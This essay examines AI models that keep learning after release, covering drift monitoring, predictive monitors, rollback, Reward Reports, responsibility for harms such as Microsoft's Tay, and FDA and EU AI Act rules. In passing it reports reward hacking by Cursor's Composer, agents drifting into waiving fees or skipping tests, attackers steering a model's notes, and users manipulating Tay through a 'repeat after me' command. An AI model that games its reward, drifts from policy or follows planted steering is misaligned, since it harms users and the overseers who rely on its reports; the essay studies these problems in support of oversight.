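Barez hopes that developers can eventually inspect a model's internals after each update to check that the mechanisms behind refusal are still intact. He compares this to checking that a car's brakes are still connected to its wheels. Such checks might take little enough compute to run on every update, and might detect damage before behaviour changes. But current methods mostly describe a fixed model, and nobody has mature tools for following a mechanism through thousands of updates.

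Kaplan offers some support for the idea. His measurements of the model's internal activity changed steadily as the harmful share rose, even while its answers with reasoning on stayed the same. However, he took those measurements with reasoning off, and the model's answers changed in that mode too. The measurements therefore don't show that looking inside the model works better than asking it the same questions with reasoning off, which is simpler and doesn't require access to the weights.

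### Testing where a model is heading

Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that nobody can fully test a general-purpose system after every change, especially if each user has a separate copy. They propose evaluating its trajectory instead, meaning how its behaviour changes as it learns. Their position paper outlines a research programme but reports no experiments.

One proposal begins with a behavioural profile, because a system's full internal state is far too large to evaluate directly. The profile would summarise the system's capabilities, such as how well it can help with chemistry, and its propensities, such as how readily it refuses or how honest it is. Psychologists similarly describe people by fairly stable traits instead of listing everything that ever happened to them. The profile leaves out particular facts the system has stored and the tools it can use, although both affect what it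 does. For example, an honest assistant is still risky if it has memorised a customer's password.

Before release, evaluators would map the profiles that a system can reach and estimate how likely it is to reach each one. After release, they would forecast which profile each copy is moving toward. Mapping is more useful against accidental drift because it shows how often ordinary use leads to a bad profile, while forecasting is more useful against an attacker, whose steering might become visible early enough to stop.

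To track how a model changes as it learns, evaluators would build sandboxes that simulate long use. For a bank's support agent that learns from its own notes to waive late fees, they could run hundreds of copies through simulated months of work. Some copies would get a fixed script of requests, including hostile ones. Others would meet simulated customers who react to what the agent does, perhaps by telling their friends that it waives fees. A third group could choose some of their own tasks. At regular intervals, the evaluators would switch learning off, test each copy's accuracy and honesty, and then turn learning back on.

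The results would be used to train a predictive monitor, a program that forecasts a copy's future profile from its current state and likely next interactions. For the bank, the monitor might learn that once waivers make up 30% of an agent's notes, the agent usually ends up ignoring the fee policy. The bank could then intervene before that happened. Pacchiardi and colleagues want the monitor to give well-calibrated probabilities and to warn its operators when a copy is becoming hard to predict.

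However, the forecasts can only be as good as the simulated customers, and simulating customers would probably be as hard for a bank as simulating programmers is for Cursor.

### Why forecasts might fail

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two obstacles that could make their proposal fail. They borrow both from the study of dynamical systems, which change over time according to a rule.

Small measurement errors might make a learning system's behavior hard to predict, as they do with the weather. Forecasters understand the equations of the atmosphere well, but tiny errors in their measurements grow until the forecast is useless. Suppose the error in a monitor's forecast of a model doubles with every update, and the forecast stops being useful when the error reaches 10 points. If the first measurement is off by 0.1 points, the forecast fails after seven updates. Making that measurement ten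 times as precise extends the forecast only to the tenth update, which Composer would reach in about two days.

The other obstacle is that a system may have several stable end states, called attractors. Suppose a coding assistant copies whichever way of working most of its notes describe. If its first customers are patient, most of its notes describe careful testing, so it tests its code and saves more notes about testing. If its first customers are in a hurry, it learns to skip the tests and keeps skipping them. Simulations that start with patient customers would never reveal this second outcome, however many were run. An attacker would only have to get the assistant to the point where most of its notes describe skipping tests, and the habit could last long after the attacker left.

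Evaluators can prove that either problem exists by finding one unexpected end state. To prove that a system has no others, they would need to know every state it could reach. Simulations that show no unexpected end states are therefore weaker evidence than they seem.

Critics may say that any general-purpose learning system will have these problems. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that only experiments can settle this, and that evaluators should start with the memory features already in use. That is a fair answer, but developers also need to know what to do if the experiments confirm the problems. The paper suggests that they could choose learning rules that make small differences shrink over time, or stop a system from learning further than the monitor can reliably predict. They could also add circuit breakers, which pause or reverse learning when forecasts become unreliable.

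Pacchiardi and colleagues don't think existing output filters are enough. They would keep them for clearly harmful replies, but expect them to miss new kinds of behaviour or catch them too late. For example, a filter for dangerous content isn't designed to block a polite message from the bank's agent that waives a fee. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that developers have a similar aim when they attack or retrain a model before release to explore what it might become, but point out that those tests can't use information about what a particular copy has since experienced.

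They also concede that adopting these measures would be voluntary. Market pressure might persuade some developers, but companies that compete on how quickly their products adapt have a reason not to pause learning.

### Limits, logs and rollback

Several simpler controls don't depend on forecasting. Barez suggests one of these, drift limits, which require a deployed model to be retested if it moves beyond a measurable distance from the tested version. He doesn't describe any of his proposals as fully developed, and the main difficulty here is choosing what to measure.

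The size of the change in the weights is easy to calculate but can mislead. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a layer whose weights have hardly changed can still produce a different output if earlier layers send it different signals. Limiting changes in those signals isn't enough either, because a developer can check them only on sample inputs, and the model may behave differently on others. A limit on behaviour, such as a maximum D on a fixed set of requests, is closer to what users care about, but it covers only the behaviour those requests test.

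A strict limit would also block good changes, such as an assistant learning how savings clubs work, so it makes sense for the limit to trigger a human review instead of an automatic rejection. If reviewers approve the change, the developer can make the new version the reference. But a developer that resets the reference every few days will bring back the gradual decline that a fixed reference is meant to prevent.

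Barez also suggests separating a model into stable parts, which would hold its safety behaviour, and adaptable parts, which would learn. Today's models don't have this separation, so developers would have to design it. Training only a LoRA layer is not enough. Kaplan trained his models this way, and Qwen's acceptable answers still fell by up to 43 points, although removing the layer would undo the damage.

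Logs of each update help a developer find out when something went wrong. Suppose a developer discovers on 1 July that its model has started writing malware, and has saved all 144 checkpoints since 1 June. It can test the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half must contain the change, and so on. Eight tests are enough to find the first faulty checkpoint if the fault persisted once it appeared. At 7,750 prompts per test, that takes 62,000 prompts, compared with more than 1.1 million for testing every checkpoint. The developer can then check the log to see what the model learned from in the five hours before that checkpoint.

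If a model learns a fault, the developer can roll it back to the last good checkpoint, much as OpenAI restored an earlier GPT-4o. But users' recent ratings are reactions to the faulty version, so training on them could teach the restored model the same fault. Any notes the faulty version saved will still affect later sessions unless the developer deletes them. Rollback also discards whatever the model learned correctly since the checkpoint, so a developer may hesitate to use it for a small problem. Pausing learning is less drastic and gives staff time to investigate, but users keep the faulty version in the meantime.

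### Reward Reports

Tests and logs record what changed, but not what the developer was trying to achieve. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a document for this purpose that developers keep revising after release. It has six sections:

- basic details of the system and who runs it
- what it optimises, and why
- whom it affects, and how they can contest its decisions
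- how the reward and the training work
- how the developer evaluates it
- how the developer will maintain it, including when to review the report, which events should trigger an earlier review, and a log of changes

Gilbert and colleagues think that publishing a new model card (a short description of a model's abilities and limits) with each version would not be enough, because a model card doesn't record why the developer chose a particular way of learning, what the developer expected to happen, or what evidence would change the developer's mind.

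A Reward Report for Composer would have listed the measures that Cursor watched but didn't reward, possibly including the editing rate. Jackson and colleagues noticed that rate falling, but Cursor could have used a report to commit in advance to a level that would trigger a review. An outsider reading the report might also have spotted the flaw in the reward.

Gilbert and colleagues worked with the designers of Meta's BlenderBot 3 on an example that raised questions such as how often Meta would retrain the chatbot, what replies would make the company take it offline, and who could veto its public use.

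Reward Reports, which describe what a model is rewarded for, suit fast learning better than a separate document for each update, because a company can change a model's weights several times a day without changing its reward. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) calls them "design receipts" and argues that they could help affected people and regulators trace harm back to a design choice. They can do so only if the company publishes them and is candid about its mistakes. Even a candid report can't detect drift. A company might also reasonably worry that publishing its exact reward would help people manipulate the model.

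### The privacy cost of watching each copy

If every user has a private copy of the model, the company may have to examine those copies to find the ones that have gone wrong. A predictive monitor reads a copy's state, which can include past conversations and saved notes. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention that a state might contain a customer's billing record, but they don't discuss how much privacy users would lose through monitoring.

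Monitoring threatens privacy most where it is most useful. Someone who tells a therapy chatbot about a drug problem may be the person it learns to harm, and also the person who least wants the company to read the conversation. Looking only at averages over all users would protect her privacy but could hide the harm. Barez thinks outside auditors would need continuous access to a learning system's training data and weights, which would make the conflict worse by giving more people a way to see what users have written.

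A company could better protect privacy by testing a copy of the assistant without reading its conversations. Software could duplicate the woman's assistant, switch off learning in the duplicate, ask it 20 standard questions about drugs and risk, and keep only the scores. Her stored notes would supply the personal background that standard tests lack. Twenty questions wouldn't detect a rise in harmful replies from 1% to 1.5%, but they would detect a much larger one. If the assistant gave harmful replies 30% of the time, the chance that all 20 replies would be harmless is less than 0.1% (0.7²⁰ ≈ 0.0008).

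Some privacy risk remains because the duplicate's replies may mention details of her life, so a program would have to grade them and then delete them. A bad score is also sensitive, because it suggests that she may be vulnerable. The company could respond to one by resetting the assistant without telling her why, which would be unsettling if she relied on it, or by having a person read her notes to find the cause. Asking her first would respect her privacy, but an assistant that has learned to encourage her drug use may also have taught her to trust it.

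## Who is responsible for what a model learned after release?

The company that runs the learning usually bears most of the responsibility, because it decides what the model learns from and whether the public gets the result. Responsibility is less clear when one customer's use changes a private copy that the developer never sees. Some philosophers think a machine could learn to do harm for which nobody deserves blame. The best-known real case of harmful learning after release is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew about 16 hours later.

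### What Tay learned, and what it only repeated

Microsoft built Tay to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24, and advertised that it would get smarter the more people talked to it. Within a day, Tay had called the Holocaust "made up" and written that black people belonged in concentration camps. According to Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016), Microsoft designed Tay to analyse the tweets people sent it and adopt their language, and hostile users taught it to be racist.

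But many of Tay's offensive tweets may have involved no learning. Users found that if they told Tay to "repeat after me", it would post whatever they typed next. PCWorld reported a common belief that Tay also learned the phrases it repeated, but Microsoft didn't say how the attack worked. It isn't publicly known whether the command was a built-in feature or something Tay had learned.

Some of Tay's offensive tweets weren't repetition. Its remark about the Holocaust was a reply to a user who asked whether it happened. Even that reply could have come from material Microsoft used before release, so Tay is weaker evidence about learning from users than its reputation suggests. Whether Tay was repeating or learning also affects who is to blame. If the repeat command was built in, it was an ordinary design flaw, and a tester could have found it in a minute by typing a slur after "repeat after me".

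In Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Peter Lee apologised and attributed Tay's tweets to a coordinated attack by some users. He wrote that the company had built filters, run user studies and stress-tested Tay, but had overlooked this particular attack, and he took "full responsibility" for that. He also argued that nobody can predict every misuse without learning from mistakes, often in public. These claims are in tension, because if a company can discover some kinds of misuse only by releasing the product, it isn't obvious what Microsoft should have foreseen.

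Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky argue in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (2017) that developers of software that learns from the public have an extra burden of care. Microsoft could have known that it couldn't list everything its chatbot Tay might say. They consider it reckless to release a bot without a clear sense of how it might develop. In 2008, they had warned that not knowing what such a system will do is itself an ethical lapse, shared by the people who design, buy, train or deploy it.

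The charge against Microsoft is stronger because it rests on specific missing precautions, not only on a duty to expect the unexpected. That duty alone would be too demanding, since any new product can fail in a way that nobody imagined. Wolf and colleagues think that staff should have monitored Tay closely enough on its first day to keep offensive tweets from the public. Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets in 16 hours, or about 100 a minute, so ten people who each checked ten a minute could have kept up. If those tweets had been held back, the attackers wouldn't have known whether their efforts were working. Microsoft could also have begun with volunteers and controlled what they said to the bot.

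The company had evidently expected some trouble. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* notes that Tay had prewritten replies on some sensitive subjects, such as Eric Garner's death in 2014 after a police officer put him in a chokehold.

### Matthias's argument that nobody is to blame

Twelve years before Tay, Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, had argued that learning machines would do harm for which nobody deserves blame. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

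1. People deserve blame for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it and could foresee what it would do.
2. If a machine keeps learning while in use, neither its maker nor its operator can sufficiently control or foresee what it will do.
3. So neither of them deserves blame for harm that results from what it learned.

Matthias starts from ordinary products. If a man burns down his house with a candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. An operating manual passes control from the maker to the user by setting out what the product will do. A learning machine can stop behaving as its manual describes. In his example, an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The maker can point out that the elevator has changed its own settings since installation. The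 elevator learns by trial and error, so the maker can't rule out errors without also stopping the learning.

Blame requires some foresight, as the first premise holds, but not foresight of the exact event. A drunk driver can't know which pedestrian he will hit, or whether he will hit anyone, yet he is to blame because he could foresee that kind of harm. Matthias rejects statistical foresight as an answer because, he writes, even if 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance, a particular elevator could still fail. This is true, but people often deserve blame for taking risks they know only as probabilities. Microsoft could have predicted that people on Twitter would try to make a chatbot say vile things, though it couldn't have predicted Tay's sentence about the Holocaust.

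The second premise fits Tay only partly, because Microsoft chose where Tay would learn and could switch it off. It fits Composer, Cursor's coding agent, even less well. Matthias's elevator changes its settings while people are riding in it, but Composer changed only when Cursor released a new checkpoint, which it did every five hours. Cursor couldn't blame a bad checkpoint entirely on its users, because it chose the reward and could have declined to release the checkpoint.

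Lack of foresight is a better defence for Cursor. Its engineers apparently didn't expect Composer to put off risky edits by asking questions, and releasing the first checkpoints with that habit may have been an honest mistake. The defence would have weakened with time. If staff noticed such a problem at noon on Monday and kept releasing a checkpoint every five hours until noon on Friday, they would release about 19 more while knowing about it.

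Even a careful company would miss some harms. Suppose a checkpoint learned to leave a security hole in one rare kind of program, and finding it would have taken far more tests than anyone could reasonably run. The company would have controlled the release without knowing about the hole, and Matthias may be right that nobody would be to blame.

He also argues that society can't do without learning machines, because fixed rules can't handle jobs such as running 16 elevators in a 90-floor building. That may be true of elevators, but society could do without Tay, and a company can sell a useful coding assistant with frozen weights.

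### Blame for the decision to release

Matthias concedes in a footnote that a maker might be to blame for selling adaptive elevators without properly warning buyers of the dangers. This moves the blame from the elevator's behaviour to the sale, which the maker fully controlled.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that a military commander can be to blame for knowingly deploying an unpredictable system that unlawfully kills civilians, and a car company's manager for allowing a vehicle on public roads while knowing that nobody can adequately predict its behaviour. They are less sure about individual engineers, who have less power over such decisions. On this view, not knowing what a model will learn doesn't excuse a company, because it was wrong to release the model without knowing.

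If the wrong lies in the release, a company that takes the same risk and causes no harm is just as blameworthy as one that causes harm. Microsoft could argue that its risk was reasonable, since some 40 million people in China were already using XiaoIce, its similar chatbot. But Lee described Tay as a test of whether such a bot would be as captivating in a "radically different cultural environment", so Microsoft knew that experience in China might be a poor guide to what would happen on American Twitter.

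Blaming companies for every uncertain release would go too far. A hospital's diagnostic program may become accurate for a minority of patients only by learning from them, which requires somebody to accept some uncertainty. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose work Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare AI with bridges. Society accepts that a bridge may collapse with nobody to blame if its builders took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would accept some harm from AI on the same terms, provided that developers make the risk as low as the technology allows and distribute it fairly.

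Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this leaves too much to engineers, who may honestly believe they did enough when the public would disagree. They point out that courts have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions to decide what counts as medical malpractice. Bridge builders have long-established standards, but nobody has agreed how much testing a company owes the public before it releases a checkpoint it will replace in five hours.

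### Is there a gap, and would it matter?

Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that pessimists who want to scale back or stop AI and optimists who hope to bridge the gap both wrongly assume that technology has created one. Kiener (2025) argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility, with many people responsible for the same harm. Tay is a good example, because the users who fed it slurs did wrong and so, arguably, did the people who approved its release without enough monitoring. The undetectable security hole is a weaker example, since everyone involved may have been careful.

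People could also hold the machine itself responsible, and *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (Tigard, 2021) examines how far they can do this. Criticising a learning system at least has a practical use, because a thumbs-down may change its later behaviour. But a chatbot can't pay damages, and a company could blame the machine to avoid discussing its own fault.

Peter Königs accepts that autonomous robots create responsibility gaps but thinks these needn't be a problem. Champagne replies in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* that a gap that isn't a problem makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This objection is mostly about wording, since Königs could stop using the word "gap" and still ask what people lose when a machine does harm and nobody deserves blame.

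Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the people who build and run these systems have less reason to be careful if they can routinely excuse themselves. Victims may also be less likely to get compensation, and an angry public may look for a scapegoat. These predictions about how people would behave are plausible, and they suggest that finding someone to blame is only part of what people want after a harm.

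### Blame, explanation and compensation

Suppose a city's benefits office uses an assistant that learns to keep conversations short. People leave soonest when the assistant tells them that they don't qualify, so it starts saying this to people who do. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four responsibility gaps, and all of them could appear here:

- **Culpability:** nobody could reasonably have foreseen or prevented the habit, so nobody deserves blame for it.
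- **Moral accountability:** a caseworker can't explain to an applicant why the assistant turned her away.
- **Public accountability:** the office can't explain the failure to the public, because a private contractor trained the model and won't disclose how.
- **Active responsibility:** the contractor's engineers think that their job is to shorten conversations, and nobody sees it as their job to protect applicants.

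Matthias's argument concerns only culpability. Large bureaucracies could produce all these failures long before AI, because many people contribute to each decision. Learning makes the failures harder to prevent, since the assistant can change after everyone has approved it.

The office can still owe the applicant money and an explanation when nobody is to blame. It can and should pay her missed benefits without deciding who was at fault, because it chose to use the assistant and she did nothing wrong. Engineers can often work out what caused a failure that nobody foresaw, especially if they kept a log of each update. Cursor publicly explained Composer's reward hacks, and OpenAI publicly explained ChatGPT's goblins, although neither company had intended or apparently expected the behaviour.

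Microsoft accepted blame for Tay but explained little. Secrecy about the attack may have made sense while staff were still fixing the flaw. But taking "full responsibility" is easy if outsiders can't find out what went wrong, and other developers who planned to let a chatbot learn in public could learn little from the apology.

Compensation can't replace blame and explanation. Some lawyers and policymakers have proposed compensating victims of AI accidents without finding anyone at fault. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that such schemes could draw attention away from preventing harm, and that a rich company may easily afford to pay. The applicant who has received her benefits may still want to know whether the assistant will turn her away again next year.

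### The insurance agent

In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025), the law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend imagines a case in which several parties could be responsible. A developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination by its model. A software company then retrains the model for the insurance industry. An insurance agent uses the resulting tool, and over time his use unintentionally changes it so that it illegally discriminates against clients.

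This could happen without the agent being prejudiced. Suppose the tool ranks the people he could call and learns from his sales. He sees clients only during office hours. Of every 100 people he calls in one neighbourhood, 30 buy a policy. In another, where many people work day shifts, only 20 do. The tool learns to rank people in the second neighbourhood last. If the first neighbourhood is mostly white and the second mostly black, he now offers insurance mainly to white people, though neither he nor the tool used anyone's race.

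Wilf-Townsend sees reasons for and against holding each party liable, and leaves the question open. The agent caused the change, but he didn't intend it and may understand the risks far less than the developer does. The developer knows the most about the model, but its precautions worked until other people changed the model. The software company adapted a general model to an industry with its own risks and rules.

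The software company seems to deserve most of the blame in this version of the story. It chose to make the tool learn from sales, and it should know how insurers can end up discriminating. It could have tested the tool on pairs of invented clients who differed only in where they lived. The developer would share the blame if it sold the model for retraining without warning that even harmless training can weaken safeguards, as Qi and colleagues found. The agent would also share the blame if he noticed that nearly all his clients came from one side of town and did nothing.

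Blaming one of the three parties more doesn't mean blaming the others less. When a guard carelessly leaves a door unlocked and a burglar walks in, the burglar's guilt doesn't excuse the guard. Compensation, however, has a fixed total. If the discrimination cost a client $1,000, the three parties together owe her $1,000, and liability law needs a rule for dividing it among them.

Wilf-Townsend thinks there is a strong case for holding responsible a user who deliberately changes a model to make it do something illegal. But victims may be unable to identify the user, or the user may have no money, and then they may ask why the developer made the change so easy. Similarly, the people who attacked Microsoft's chatbot Tay deserve blame, as do people who poison a model through false ratings, but Microsoft still had a duty to prepare for such attacks.

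Wolf and colleagues include the people who train a system among those who share responsibility for it. That is fair when someone fed Tay slurs to see it repeat them, but it would be unfair to a programmer who deleted a bad suggestion without knowing that she was training anything. A company can't reasonably blame people for what they taught its model if it never got their meaningful consent to teach it.

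### When users have control but not knowledge

The agent's share of responsibility also depends on whether he has his own copy of the tool. Suppose 500 agents train one shared model. No single agent has much influence on it, and an agent who meets clients in the evening gets the same skewed list as everyone else. Only the software company can see the pattern across all 500 agents, change what the model learns from, or restore an earlier version. The company is then responsible for the discrimination in much the same way that Cursor was responsible for Composer's habits.

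If each agent has a private copy of the model, the agent's own sales produced the skewed list. He therefore contributed more to the problem, but he is no better able to detect it, because he sees only his own list and a low position for one neighbourhood may look like sound business advice. The company may not notice either if it never examines individual copies.

Wilf-Townsend is more broadly concerned that learning after release could separate control over a model from knowledge about it. Large AI developers currently create their models' abilities and safeguards and know the most about testing them, which makes them the obvious people to hold responsible. If users could make lasting changes to their own copies, they would gain some of that control without the expertise, while developers, who would still have the expertise, could argue that they no longer controlled what the copies did.

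The strength of that argument depends partly on where the copies run. If they run on the company's servers, the company can still test them and limit what they learn, although testing may intrude on users' privacy. A company that could take these steps but chose not to hasn't lost control. If a copy runs on the agent's own computer, the company may be unable to inspect or repair it. Even then, the company decided before release how far a copy could change and what it would learn from. Wilf-Townsend suggests that regulators may want to set rules for those decisions.

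Matthias's point about operating manuals suggests that a company could fairly hold the agent responsible for his copy only if it showed him what the copy had learned, gave him a test he could run and understand, and let him restore the original. A manual can make a user responsible because it describes what the product will do, but one written at release can't do that for a tool that keeps changing. Without these measures, the agent would take the blame for a tool he had no practical way to check or correct.

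## What does the law require of a system that changes after release?

American and European law both allow a system to keep learning after release. For medical and other high-risk uses, the company is expected to describe the changes beforehand and have the system assessed again if it goes beyond them. Few of the rules for ordinary chatbots and coding tools specifically address learning. If a system learns something dangerous and hurts somebody, liability law determines who pays. Courts have ruled on very little of this so far, and the main European rules don't apply until 2027 and 2028.

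Suppose a company sells an assistant that asks people about their symptoms and tells them whether to see a doctor. The company built it on another developer's general model and retrains it every five hours on users' ratings. People like to hear that they are fine, so the assistant may learn to reassure them too readily. Data protection law limits what the company may do with users' conversations, but other laws govern changes to the assistant.

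### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulators faced this problem early. In a 2019 article in *Science* about "regulatory lockdown", Boris Babic and colleagues asked whether a regulator should authorise only the version it examined or an algorithm that can adapt. Hatherley and Sparrow explain that the first option gives up much of the benefit of learning, while the second exposes patients to risks that develop after approval. Babic and colleagues wanted regulators to rely more on continuous monitoring, and to check that a system stays reliable on new data and treats similar patients alike.

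The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, has tried to get the benefits of both. A company normally needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. If each update to the symptom assistant were such a change, that would mean about 1,750 applications a year. Since December 2022, federal law has let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device, and the company can then make the planned changes without asking again. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan has three parts:

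- a description of each planned change, including how often it will happen, whether software or a person will carry it out, and whether all devices will change in the same way
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing it, with pass marks that the company sets in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together

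The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025, according to National Law Review. Healthcare Dive reports that the agency has already authorised plans through all three of its main routes for approving devices.

For the symptom assistant, a plan might allow retraining on new patients' records as long as the assistant still sends at least 97% of real emergencies to a doctor. The FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the last modified version, which should help catch the kind of slow decline that Feng and colleagues simulated. The company should keep its test data separate from its training data, and generally collect the two at different clinics. It must also commit to recording any version that fails and not releasing it, unless the cause lies outside the plan.

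A five-hour update cycle is hard to fit into this scheme. If the assistant tells a man with chest pain to stay at home, the company gets his rating at once but may wait days for the diagnosis it needs to tell whether the advice was right. To train on ratings, the company would have to show the FDA that doing so keeps the device safe, and GPT-4o's history suggests that this would be difficult. In practice, a plan would probably lead the company to update more slowly and gather better evidence.

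Frequent updates also give a test more chances to miss a bad version. Suppose one in ten new versions of the assistant is worse than it should be, and the test catches 95% of those. With 1,752 versions a year, about nine bad ones would reach patients. Each might last only five hours, until the next update, but someone having a heart attack could use it in that time.

The FDA doesn't rule out fast learning, and it is willing to consider plans in which software updates itself. It regards such plans as more complex, though, and encourages companies to discuss them with the agency first. It also suggests that companies set "boundaries or guardrails" for automatic updates. The plan must keep the device within its intended use, so the symptom assistant couldn't learn to prescribe drugs.

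Learning from users creates its own difficulty under these conditions. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that a company can test, and a plan to let the system learn whatever users teach it isn't specific. Composer's habit of putting off risky edits, for example, couldn't have appeared in a list of planned changes. A change control plan can deal with such a habit only if it affects something the company has promised to measure.

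The guidance isn't binding, but if a company departs from an authorised plan, the FDA would generally regard the device as adulterated and misbranded, legal terms for a product that a company may not sell. The FDA can then ask a court to have the product seized or its sale stopped. The company also has to keep its users informed, and the FDA recommends telling them that updates may change how the device performs and describing the changes made so far. Devices that carry a unique identifier on their label need a new one for each new version. If every checkpoint counts as a version, the symptom assistant might need 1,752 identifiers a year, which also suggests that the rules were written for products that change less often.

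The law also stops drift from passing from one product to another. Many devices reach the American market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change control plan, the new device must be compared with the version the FDA authorised before any changes were made under the plan. If a symptom assistant has grown steadily more reassuring under such a plan, a competitor can't use the changed version as its benchmark unless the FDA has cleared that version in a later application.

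In 2022, Hatherley and Sparrow shared a common worry that the FDA, in its earlier proposals, had said little about how anyone would monitor an adaptive system and had even suggested that manufacturers might do it themselves. In its later guidance, the FDA asks for much more detail about monitoring, but the manufacturer still does most of it. This is normal for medical devices, and the FDA could hardly monitor every product itself, but it means the company that profits from an update is also the first to judge whether it worked.

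They also point out that if each hospital's copy learns separately, someone has to monitor every copy. More copies also make it more likely that one will go badly wrong and discredit the rest. If each copy has a one in 10,000 chance of doing so, and the copies fail independently, the chance that at least one does is about 1% for 100 copies but 63% for 10,000 (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). In its guidance on such local changes, the FDA asks companies to explain which local conditions justify a change, but an explanation written in advance doesn't reduce the number of copies that need monitoring.

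### The European exemption for planned learning

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule but checks some of the companies that use it less strictly. The Act defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so its drafters expected some systems to learn. Its strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or act as safety components in medical devices. Before selling such a system, its provider (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) must carry out a conformity assessment to establish whether the system meets those requirements.

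Article 43(4) of the AI Act requires a new assessment when a system undergoes a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the initial assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Article 43(4) exempts a system that continues to learn, as long as its provider determined the changes in advance and included them in the technical documentation. Both articles appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the latest changes marked.

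A change needs a new assessment only if it is both unplanned and important. If the provider of a symptom assistant documented in advance that updates would improve its advice on rashes, an update that did so wouldn't need a new assessment. If the assistant unexpectedly stopped recognising heart attacks, the provider would probably need a new assessment before offering that version, and would also have to correct the fault. An unplanned change in how the assistant greets people wouldn't need a new assessment, because it isn't important.

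The Act requires a detailed description of the planned changes and of how the provider will keep the system compliant. A provider might try to make the exemption cover everything by writing that the system's behaviour may change in response to feedback, but that would fit the requirement poorly. The Act doesn't specify how detailed the description has to be, and a provider could describe the learning procedure exactly and still know little about what the system would learn. A description that set limits on the results, like the 97% figure for emergencies, would be more useful, but no authority has yet had to decide whether such limits are enough.

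The Act also requires providers to assess their own systems, without an outside body, for most of the high-risk uses it lists, including recruitment, credit and education (Article 43(2)). A company that sells a recruitment tool that keeps learning therefore describes the planned changes itself and decides whether the tool complies. The symptom assistant may face a stricter check, because medical devices are assessed under medical device law, which can involve an independent body. In the United States, the FDA must authorise the plan before the company can use it.

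Two other provisions apply once learning starts. If a high-risk system continues to learn after release, Article 15(4) requires its provider to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. The symptom assistant poses this risk because people it has falsely reassured will rate it, and the next version will learn from their ratings. The rule probably requires the provider to act, but it doesn't specify what to do or how much bias may remain.

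Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to monitor their high-risk systems after release and check that the systems still comply. Providers must write a monitoring plan but no longer have to follow a European Commission template, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). This flexibility could help a company with an unusual product, but it also makes plans harder to compare. A more basic weakness, according to Pacchiardi and colleagues, is that developers usually calibrate their monitors on the version they tested before release. As the system learns, such a monitor may flag things the system now does correctly and miss new failures.

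The record-keeping rules weren't designed for a system with hundreds of versions either. The Act requires a provider to keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, but the minimum for automatic logs is only six months. The symptom assistant would go through about 876 versions in that time. A patient who discovered in December that the assistant had misled her in January might find that the company still had a full description of how the assistant was supposed to learn, but not the logs from the day she used it.

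The Act is also unclear about who makes a modification when a system learns from its customers. Under Article 25, a hospital or another third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the duties of its provider. The original provider is then no longer responsible for that system under the Act, though it must still hand over information and give technical help. This works well if the hospital deliberately retrains the symptom assistant. The wording could also cover a hospital whose nurses merely used the assistant while its copy learned from them, but that would be unfair to a customer that didn't choose what the copy learned from and couldn't inspect it.

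### A learning system that stays under the old rules

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for recruitment, credit and similar uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU postponed them partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies had published only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Until the others exist, a provider has no standard way to show that its learning system meets the requirements on accuracy or bias.

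Systems already on the market get a further exemption. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the Act covers an older high-risk system only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date, which authorities are to judge by type and model. (Systems for public authorities are subject to further rules.)

The exemption for older products whose design hasn't changed could be a large loophole for systems that learn. Suppose the company releases the symptom assistant in July 2028, a month before the rules apply, and keeps the same architecture, reward and training procedure for years, while the assistant's weights and advice change every five hours. The company could argue that the design never changed, because it always included learning. A regulator could reply that an assistant with entirely different weights has a different design, regardless of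 how they changed. The regulator's reading fits the purpose of the rule better, because the exemption protects companies that leave an old product alone. But the company's reading isn't absurd, and the company would have a financial reason to argue for it.

### Can many small updates each escape review?

Both the exemption for older systems and the duty to reassess depend on someone deciding that a change is large. A company that updates every five hours can avoid large changes without trying to, because it makes many small ones instead.

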